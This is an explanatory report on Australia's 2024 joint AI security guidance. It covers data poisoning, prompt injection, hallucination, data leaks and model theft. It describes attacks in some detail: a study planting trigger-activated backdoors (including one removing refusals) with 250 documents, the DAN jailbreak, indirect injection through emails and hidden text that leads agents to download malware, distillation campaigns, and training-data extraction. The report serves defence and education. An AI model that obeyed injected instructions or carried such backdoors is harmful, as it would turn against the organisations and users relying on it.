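# "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence": Australia's joint cyber security guidance of January 2024

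## What the guidance is, who issued it and whether anyone must follow it

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* is a 15-page guide for organisations on using artificial intelligence (AI) systems securely. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it on 24 January 2024 with 14 agencies from ten other countries. The agencies describe five kinds of threat to AI systems and the people who rely on them, and ask organisations twelve questions about how they choose, run and protect such systems. The guide is advice that no law obliges anyone to follow, though other rules require Australian government bodies to take some of the same measures.

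### The issuing agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the Australian government agency that gathers foreign electronic intelligence and, through its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), advises governments, businesses and the public on protecting their systems. It sits in the Defence portfolio, and its *ASD Annual Report 2024–25* opens with a letter to the Minister for Defence, sent under the Intelligence Services Act 2001. The same Act gives ASD the function of advising on cyber security.

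In its launch notice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence*, ASD described the guide as "co-sealed". Agencies co-seal a document when they issue it under all their names and endorse the text together. Co-sealing gives advice more weight and a wider audience, but it creates no obligation in any of the countries concerned. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) named these partners:

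- United States: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the National Security Agency
- United Kingdom: the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK)
- Canada: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- New Zealand: the National Cyber Security Centre and CERT NZ
- Germany: the Federal Office for Information Security
- Israel: the National Cyber Directorate
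- Japan: the National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity, and the Cabinet Office's Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy
- Norway: the National Cyber Security Centre
- Singapore: the Cyber Security Agency
- Sweden: the National Cybersecurity Center.

Some partners put the guide on their own websites. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) appeared on the day of publication, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) a day later.

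### Readers, scope and layout

ASD's pages differ on how large an organisation the guide is for. The launch notice was for "medium businesses to large organisations", while the web version was labelled for small and medium business, large organisations and infrastructure, and government. In the guide itself, the agencies ask everyone involved with an AI system, from programmers to marketers, to learn which threats apply to them. A very small firm would struggle with parts of it, because the advice about separate development and production environments, or about connecting an AI system to existing detection tools, assumes that someone in the organisation runs them.

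The guide is about using AI systems, and it refers developers to the joint *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The two roles overlap, though. A hospital that adapts a bought model with its own records is a user and, to some extent, a developer. The guide includes advice for organisations like this, such as keeping backups of the training data and finding out where that data came from.

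After a short introduction the text defines AI and three of its sub-fields (machine learning, natural language processing and generative AI). The five numbered threats come next:

1. data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from
2. input manipulation, meaning inputs that an attacker has crafted to misdirect a model
3. hallucination, or false content that a generative model presents as fact
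4. risks to privacy and intellectual property when staff give information to an AI system
5. model stealing, in which an outsider builds an approximate copy of a model from its answers.

Every threat except the fourth has a short case study. The twelve questions follow, each with a paragraph or a list of measures. The guidance ends with a reading list of 20 entries, most of them published by the issuing agencies.

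### Basic terms

The agencies use several technical terms without explaining them. A model is the central component of an AI system. It turns an input into a prediction, a decision or new content by applying patterns learned from data. Training is the process of learning those patterns, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs fit the examples in the data. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller, round of training that adapts a trained model to a particular task. A prompt is the input a person or program gives a model, usually a question or instruction in ordinary language. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or code.

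A self-hosted AI system is one that an organisation runs itself, such as a downloaded model on its own servers. A third-party AI system is one that a supplier runs for the organisation, such as a chatbot that staff use through a browser. Much of the advice depends on this difference. An organisation that hosts its own model can back it up and record every login to the machines that hold it. A supplier's customer usually cannot do either, so it has to rely on the contract and what the supplier discloses.

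Two further terms, "AI agent" and "harness", are not in the guide but matter for judging it today. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) give browsing external content, executing code and calling other systems as examples of such actions. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, plans its steps and checks its output. A model on its own only produces output, and the harness determines whether that output leads to an action such as sending an email or deleting a file.

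### Where the guide came from

The agencies wrote the guide as a companion to the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which they had published jointly in November 2023, with NCSC-UK in the lead. The *Guidelines* address providers of AI systems, including companies that build on another company's model. Organisations that only bought or used AI had no joint guidance of their own until January 2024.

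Much of the content has a forerunner in *An introduction to artificial intelligence*, a shorter text for individuals as well as organisations that the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) published on 24 November 2023. The one-sentence definition of AI is identical in both. Each names five risks, of which data poisoning, adversarial inputs and privacy appear in both. The joint guide omits the earlier text's other two, criminals' use of generative AI for scams and disinformation and their use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, presumably because they threaten organisations whether or not those organisations use AI themselves. It adds hallucination and model stealing, at least as headings.

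The introduction also contained five questions for organisations, about:

- understanding the system and its risks
- secure design
- the supply chain
- privacy obligations
- who is accountable for oversight, or if something goes wrong.

Four of the joint guide's twelve questions cover roughly the same ground as the 2023 text, with secure design and the supply chain now combined in one question. The other eight are new, and several cover standard cyber security practice, such as multi-factor authentication, control of privileged accounts, backups and logging. The joint guide is weaker on accountability. The 2023 text included a direct question about who was accountable for overseeing the AI system. The nearest equivalent in the joint guide is advice to define roles and responsibilities in an incident response plan, which covers incidents but not the ordinary running of the system.

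Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP, *New rules warn of AI data poisoning, attacks and theft*, noted that the guide came out one week after the Australian government's interim response on safe and responsible AI, which outlined plans for both mandatory and voluntary rules. The law was therefore still unsettled when organisations received the security advice. The academics Dudley-Nicholson interviewed were favourable. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, called the guide a "great first step", and Simon Lucey, who directed the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, said that the risks were real and that the cause of an AI system's mistake is often very hard to trace.

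### Whether anyone must follow it

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) attaches its usual disclaimer to the guide: the material is general and not legal advice, and the Commonwealth (the federal government) accepts no liability for loss that results from relying on it. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) ends with the same wording. The agencies also wrote in the guide that there were "limited regulations to ensure AI systems are secure", and that organisations therefore had to weigh the risks of each system carefully for themselves.

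That description still largely fits private organisations in Australia in late 2026. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) describes an approach of reviewing and adapting laws, setting up an Australian AI Safety Institute and working with other countries. A company that uses AI must therefore comply mainly with general legislation, such as the Privacy Act 1988 and, if it runs critical infrastructure, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018.

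For federal government bodies the description is out of date. Their rules come from the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), in which the Department of Home Affairs prescribes how government entities must protect their people, information and resources. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Annual Release* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the date of the latest edition. A law firm's briefing on the previous edition, Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, explains whom the framework binds:

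- Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are most departments and agencies, must comply.
- Corporate Commonwealth entities and wholly owned Commonwealth companies should treat it as better practice.
- State and territory agencies must apply it when they hold or access classified Commonwealth material.
- Private suppliers must apply the relevant parts when a contract, deed or direction requires it.

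The 2025 edition added a section on AI. According to Mallesons, entities must put AI technologies through the same authorisation process as other technology systems, whether they host them internally or externally. With some exceptions, they must also follow the government's policy for the responsible use of AI. The Australian Government's *Artificial intelligence* page explains that, under this policy, agencies appoint accountable officials and publish statements about how they use AI. Within government, these officials fill the gap that the joint guide left on accountability. The 2026 edition added material on training in AI use, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026).

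Home Affairs can act without waiting for the yearly cycle. Its Secretary may issue directions that the head of each entity must obey, according to the department's *Protective security directions under PSPF* page. In February 2025 the Secretary used this power to ban the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government systems. A 2026 direction, listed among the department's current documents, requires entities to reduce the risks of vulnerable legacy systems because of what attackers can now do with AI. The department's *Policy Advisory* on generative AI lets staff use such tools with information marked OFFICIAL, the marking for routine government business, on conditions that include limits on who hosts the product. The joint guide, by contrast, leaves an organisation to find out where a supplier keeps its data and decide whether that is acceptable.

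The Australian Signals Directorate's catalogue of cyber security controls, the *Information security manual (September 2026)* (ISM, 2026), is not binding by itself. An organisation must comply only if legislation, or a direction under lawful authority, compels it. For federal entities, much of that compulsion comes from the PSPF, which requires them to develop their cyber security strategies in accordance with the ISM. Government contracts also often require suppliers to meet the ISM as a minimum standard. Even then, an organisation selects and tailors the controls for each system, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

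The Essential Eight are the eight basic protective measures that ASD has ranked as most effective. They are also voluntary for most businesses, but federal entities must apply them to Maturity Level Two on ASD's scale from zero to three, according to a summary by the security company Cyble. The eight include multi-factor authentication, restricted administrator privileges and regular backups, so a department that meets its Essential Eight obligations has largely answered three of the guide's twelve questions. The national auditor has criticised agencies for not fully complying, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, from May 2026. The article concerns a Home Affairs advisory about AI-assisted attacks, which refers agencies to the Essential Eight and the ISM for their defences. iTnews calls the advisory mandatory, while the Department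 of Home Affairs describes it as official advice.

The joint guide has little visible place in this structure. It does not appear in Mallesons' account of the AI requirements in the PSPF. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026), a chapter of the ISM, refer readers to two later publications, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* and *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for more on AI agents and hardening AI applications. The Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2026) contain a control requiring organisations to have a policy on staff use of general-purpose AI, also without reference to the guide.

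Some of the guide's advice has nonetheless reached the ISM in a firmer form. In 2024 the agencies suggested that customers find out whether a supplier would retrain its model on their inputs. Since March 2026 the ISM has included a control against using an organisation's data this way without the data owner's informed and explicit consent. An assessor can audit an organisation against that control, but not against the guide's questions.

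Outside the issuing agencies, the clearest case of adoption is in health care. The Australian Digital Health Agency's entry for *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in a catalogue for people who build and install digital health systems, lists the guide as an active "Standard". But the same entry categorises it as a "Guidance Document", and the agency disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the linked page. A clinic's software supplier could reasonably treat the guide as recommended reading, but the listing does not make the guide's questions mandatory.

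### Differences between versions

The US agency CISA listed six threats when it announced the guide, but the sixth, re-identification of anonymised data, is not in the published text. Re-identification means working out whose records are in a data set without names. ASD had described this privacy concern in its November 2023 introduction, so CISA's staff may have worked from a draft that still included it, though this is a guess.

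The agencies warned in the guide that its measures might need revisiting as AI changed, but by November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate had barely changed the main text. At the end of 2024, the web page still listed the day of publication as its last update. The reading list has since been changed to credit a set of Canadian privacy principles to Canada's privacy commissioner instead of the cyber security centre.

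A copy of the page from November 2026 has two other differences, which may or may not be deliberate. It lacks the case study on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to be abusive, but words are also missing from the paragraphs that followed the case study, and a copying fault could explain both gaps. It also lacks the entry for the Essential Eight. The other 19 entries in that list are intact, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that an editor chose to remove this one.

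The one clear addition is a box at the top of the page headed "At a glance". It lists four actions: keep sensitive or classified information out of AI tools unless somebody has approved its use, check AI-generated results carefully, learn how the tools use and store data, and follow the organisation's policies. These actions are for individual staff, whereas the twelve questions are for whoever runs the organisation's systems. The box deals with leaks and false answers, but not with poisoned data, manipulated inputs or stolen models, which the rest of the page covers.

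## Poisoned training data and manipulated inputs

An attacker can make an AI system go wrong by tampering with the data its model learns from or with the inputs it receives in use. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* puts these two threats first. The difference between them matters most for recovery, because a poisoned model stays faulty after the attacker has gone, and the organisation has to retrain or replace it. A manipulated input may cause harm, but it does not change the model, which should respond normally to the next ordinary input.

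### How data poisoning works

Training fits a model's parameters to the examples in its data without checking whether they are true. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraud from records of past payments, each marked as fraudulent or genuine. If someone with access to the records marks the fraudulent payments to one kind of account as genuine, the model learns to let such payments through. It may do as well as before on all other payments, so the bank's overall accuracy figures would barely change, and the bank might learn of the problem only from its losses.

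The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners named five ways for bad data to reach a model:

- An attacker inserts new data into the training set.
- An attacker alters data that is already there, as in the bank example.
- The organisation takes its data from a source that somebody has already poisoned.
- An attacker tampers with the data for fine-tuning.
- People give the model false or poor feedback on its answers, and the model learns from it.

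An organisation can guard its own storage against tampering, but it has much less control over data it gets from elsewhere, and feedback usually comes from people it does not know.

The agencies' case study was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had designed Tay to learn from its conversations with users, so they could poison its training data without breaking into anything. Some did so deliberately by sending it abusive messages, and Tay began to abuse other people. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

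Tay is an easy example to understand, but slightly misleading. The damage was public within hours, whereas a competent attacker would want it to stay hidden. Most chatbots today also do not update their parameters during a conversation. A supplier may still save conversations and train a later model on them, so users could still corrupt a model through what they type, but more slowly.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

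Tay's users sent it a great many messages, but when the agencies wrote the guide, it was unclear how much data an attacker would need to poison the language model behind a modern chatbot. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because they learn from so much text that most attackers couldn't plant even 0.1% of it.

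Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text.

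The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of an opening passage from an ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

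Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked about equally well on both. If it had required 0.1% of the largest model's data, an attacker would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

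To check whether the result depended on this particular backdoor, the team took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen mattered far more than their share of the data. Packing many of them close together made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model then adjusted to them fewer times.

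In another experiment, with a more dangerous backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor in the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the backdoor.

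These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison any model. The largest model in the study is small compared with the leading commercial ones, and suppliers usually filter their data and train a model further before they sell it. When the team continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They had too few cases to explain the variation. Gibberish is also easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal. The more important finding is that larger models did not take more documents to poison, which removes the main reason for thinking that their size protects them.

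A large training set therefore does not assure an organisation buying a model that the model has not been poisoned. The buyer usually cannot examine the data, and its own tests are unlikely to include a trigger it does not know about. The agencies advise choosing suppliers that are open about how they developed and tested their systems. This is sensible, but a supplier that trains on billions of web pages can describe its precautions without being able to show that a few hundred poisoned pages are absent. The buyer should therefore also consider what harm a wrong output could do before anyone noticed it.

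An organisation that fine-tunes a model is better placed to find poisoned data, since its own data set may be small enough to check. It should check the data, particularly if outside contractors supplied the examples, because adding clean examples is unlikely to dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. A backup will help only if the organisation made it before the poisoning.

### Adversarial examples

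An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model get it wrong. The agencies illustrate this with a music-sharing service that uses AI to check every upload for copyright infringement. A user slightly speeds up a protected song and uploads it. Listeners still recognise the song, but the check finds too weak a match with the patterns it learned from the originals. The system records the upload as clean, and the service publishes it without the right to do so.

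Research papers often give a mathematical definition. For a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*), although a person would give both inputs the same label. Someone who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will work best. The user of the music service doesn't need a copy, because every upload either passes or fails, and the user can try different speeds until a version gets through.

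The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the attacker here manipulates the model while it is in use, not during training. The copyright check may have learned from accurate data. Restoring an earlier copy would not help, because it has the same weakness. The service could retrain the check on sped-up songs, which should catch this trick, but users could then try changing the pitch. Anyone who can submit an input can attempt an adversarial example, whereas poisoning requires some influence over the training data.

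ASD was still warning about this kind of attack, also called "model evasion", in May 2026. It advised organisations that use AI for cyber defence to protect that AI against it, according to Digital Watch's *Australia's ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*. Evading these models could do more harm than letting a pirated song through, since a model that screens files for malicious software could fail to detect it.

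### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

The agencies group adversarial examples with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a model's input to override those of its operator or user. Adversarial examples can work against almost any trained model, whereas prompt injection works only against models that act on instructions in ordinary language.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 paper by David C, NCSC-UK's technical director for platforms research, explains prompt injection by comparing it with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into an SQL command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes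 the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model offers no such separation. An application typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents into one long prompt. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from all those before it. Developers can label the documents as data, or train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But they work by changing how likely each response is, whereas a database applies a fixed rule.

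### From DAN to the poisoned email

The agencies' case study for prompt injection was "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a prompt used to jailbreak the chatbot ChatGPT, that is, to make it ignore its safety restrictions. Users asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who was free of those restrictions, and it then gave answers it would otherwise have refused. OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, tried to block the prompt, but users got round the block several times with new versions.

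With DAN, the user is the attacker and also receives the answer. This matters to an organisation that runs a public chatbot, because a customer might get the chatbot to say something offensive or disclose confidential information. The damage is largely limited to what the chatbot can say and what information it can access.

Indirect prompt injection comes through material that the model reads, and the attacker may never use the system at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD wrote with agencies from four other countries in May 2026, gives the example of an AI agent that monitors an organisation's email. Step by step, such an attack could go as follows:

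1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions meant for the agent.
2. The agent opens the email as part of its normal work, and the harness (the software around the model) adds the text to the model's prompt.
3. The model treats the instructions as part of its task and asks the harness to download a file.
4. The harness downloads the file with the agent's own permissions, and the organisation now has malicious software on its network.

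No employee has clicked on anything or typed an unusual request. Training staff to recognise suspicious emails would not help much, because the agent may act before anyone reads the message.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that a web search, like an email, can bring hostile text into an agent's prompt. David C describes a recruitment system that scores job applications, and an applicant who hides an instruction to the model in a CV. The security writer Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, reported a demonstration by the researcher Michael Bargury, who shared a document that looked like a company meeting policy. It contained about 300 words of instructions in tiny white type, which a person would probably miss but a model would read. The victim simply asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting.

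The 2024 guide does not describe this kind of attack. Its definition of prompt injection mentions "hidden commands", which could cover a doctored email, but a reader whose only example was DAN would probably monitor what staff and customers typed and overlook incoming email. Other official texts soon addressed the attack, including the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which lists indirect prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

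### Whether prompt injection can be cured

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so an organisation can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

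He is particularly doubtful about filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against products that claim to stop all prompt injection. He puts more trust in ordinary software that restricts what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He recommends that a model reading someone's material have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools that the organisation would let a stranger use.

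David C refers to a design that goes further, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The system plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside material, so an email can supply information, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the plan. This makes agents less useful, since an agent often has to read something before it can tell what to do next. A hostile email could also still distort a summary of its own contents. Even so, the design shows that an organisation can prevent some of the worst results without fixing the model's underlying weakness.

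The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) has also emphasised the software around the model, in an update on harnesses as tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* dates the update to 13 July 2026. ASD concluded that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that a good harness with mid-range models can match the results of the most advanced ones. One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them. ASD warned that attackers can use such harnesses too.

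The July update does not discuss prompt injection, but its conclusion implies that a harness that lets a model do more also lets an injected instruction do more. In September 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published guidance on the security of harnesses. Its announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, describes the harness as an influence on security, governance and operational risk. iTnews ran a blunter headline, *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, with the summary "Urges harness controls". If the headline is accurate, ASD's position is somewhat firmer than that of David C, who wrote that complete mitigation "may never" come, though the practical advice is much the same.

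The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof draws on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*. It is consistent with the history of DAN, in which users answered each new restriction with a new prompt.

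Unlike Vassilev's argument, David C's depends on how present language models work. If a future model kept instructions and data apart, David C's objection would lose much of its force, but Vassilev's would still apply to the model's guardrails. Vassilev's proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it, so better guardrails can still be worth having, as long as nobody treats them as complete protection.

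The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists prompt injection among the attacks that developers still have work to do on. It also lists memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile material in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. Memory poisoning is an exception to the rule that a manipulated input leaves no lasting fault. The model's parameters stay the same, but the agent keeps reading the planted note until someone finds and deletes it.

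## False answers, leaked information and copied models

The other three threats in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* can arise without anyone tampering with a model or tricking it. A model can hallucinate in reply to an honest question, staff can leak data while doing their work, and a competitor can copy a model by asking it ordinary questions.

### Hallucination

A language model writes by predicting likely text, which can be false. Legal citations, for example, follow a fixed pattern of party names, court and year, so a model that has learned from thousands of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. Unless a developer has added a check, nothing compares the citation with a record of real cases.

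The agencies do not explain why a cyber security guide covers hallucinations, which can happen without an attacker. The most likely reason is that security includes keeping information accurate as well as secret. A false figure in a company's accounts does much the same damage whether an intruder or a chatbot put it there. Attackers can also exploit hallucinations. If a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

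The guide's case study is a legal brief filed in Mata v. Avianca, in the Southern District of New York. In 2023 a judge reportedly found at least six invented cases in it. The lawyer had used ChatGPT for research and swore that he "was unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the court imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

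Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but it did not. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained 1,352 cases in April 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Among the US entries, Vaquill counted 14 involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. More than half of the US entries involved people representing themselves, and some record only a warning. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because the total number of AI-assisted filings is unknown.

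One Australian example is Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2), which the Federal Circuit and Family Court decided in January 2025. A lawyer had filed submissions containing non-existent cases and invented quotations from a tribunal's decision, and admitted using ChatGPT. The judge referred the lawyer to the New South Wales legal services regulator.

Specialist products reduce the problem but don't remove it. Many legal research tools retrieve real documents first and have the model write its answer from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The products have probably improved since those tests, but in April 2026 a US appeals court was still dealing with errors by a lawyer who had used one of them. Somebody has to open the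 sources to check them, because a chatbot asked whether its own sources are real can hallucinate that answer too.

### Information that staff give to a supplier

When an employee pastes a document into a third-party chatbot, the supplier receives a copy and usually stores it for some time. The supplier may also train a later model on the document, and that model might reproduce parts of it for other users. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn mainly about training. But submitting the document already discloses it to the supplier, and a break-in there could expose it even if no model is trained on it.

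Suppliers mostly treat business and consumer accounts differently. By late 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ruled out training their general models on business customers' content without permission, but allowed training on consumers' conversations, depending on each user's settings. A business contract may therefore protect an organisation well against training, but it does not cover an employee who uses a personal account.

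Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the NSW Reconstruction Authority, the disaster recovery agency for New South Wales, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT without authorisation. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet contained information about 2,031 people in a program for flood-prone homes, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information, but not passport, Medicare or tax file numbers. The public announcement came in early October, more than six months after the upload, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025).

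The authority found no evidence that anyone had published the data or that a third party had accessed it, and arranged for continued monitoring of the internet and the dark web. Monitoring could find a published copy of the spreadsheet but could not show whether a model had learned from the data. The authority has since introduced technical controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems. These measures should protect it better than a written policy alone, because they work even when an employee forgets the policy or is in a hurry.

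### How queries can copy a model

The agencies illustrate model stealing with an insurance company whose model gives customers quotes. A competitor queries the model until it can build a replica, and so benefits from the insurer's investment without sharing the cost.

A simple version, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose the insurer calculates a yearly car premium as

premium = *b* + *r* × (car's value) + *c* × (number of past claims)

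The competitor knows which details matter, because the quote form asks for them, but it does not know *b*, *r* or *c*. It requests three quotes:

| Car's value | Past claims | Quote |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | $1,100 |
| $30,000 | 0 | $1,400 |
| $20,000 | 1 | $1,300 |

An extra $10,000 of value adds $300, so *r* is 3%. A past claim adds $200, which is *c*. Subtracting 3% of $20,000 from the first quote leaves $500, which is *b*. The competitor can now work out quotes it never requested, such as $2,100 for a $40,000 car with two past claims.

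A real pricing model would have more factors, and they would interact. A past claim might raise the price more for a 20-year-old driver than for a 50-year-old. Six factors with ten possible values each would give a million combinations, but the competitor would not need a quote for every one, because similar customers usually get similar prices. It might collect 20,000 varied quotes, train its own model on them, and then request another 1,000 to test the copy. If the copy was within 2% of the real price for most customers, the competitor could use it to undercut the insurer.

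The copy would still be worth less than the original. The competitor would not have the insurer's claims records, so it would not know which prices were profitable, and the copy would go out of date when the insurer changed its prices.

### Large-scale copying of language models

The same approach works on language models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about companies that distilled competitors' models in violation of the terms of use.

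In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending its Claude models more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetition and narrow focus on valuable skills such as coding. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to The Decoder, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model.

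In September, three of the US agencies behind the 2024 guide, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

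At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models and did not break into a database or defeat encryption, so ordinary defences against intruders would not have been enough.

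The AI companies have an interest in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for US controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges shows that somebody considered the answers valuable enough to collect on a huge scale, but not how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying rather than its developer's own work. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had left copiers with around 90% to 99% less data.

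### Training data extraction

Queries can also reveal some of the data behind a model. The agencies include this under model stealing, although it can harm the people described in the data, whereas stealing a model harms its owner.

The guidance's case study on extracting training data comes from the only research paper it cites in a footnote. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much training text an outsider could recover without already having it. They called a passage extractable if someone with no access to the training data could write a prompt that made the model output it exactly. To exclude coincidences, they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Newly written news articles, excluding quotations, had shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with older training data, so the researchers doubled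 that figure to set the minimum.

The researchers started with nine models whose training data was public and generated a billion tokens from each. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was copied from the training data. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's training data secret, so the team compared its output with nine terabytes of public text, mostly from the web. At first ChatGPT seemed much safer, with only 0.02% of its output copied. Then the researchers found a repetitive prompt that stopped it responding in its usual chatbot style and made it produce training text about 150 times as often. They spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

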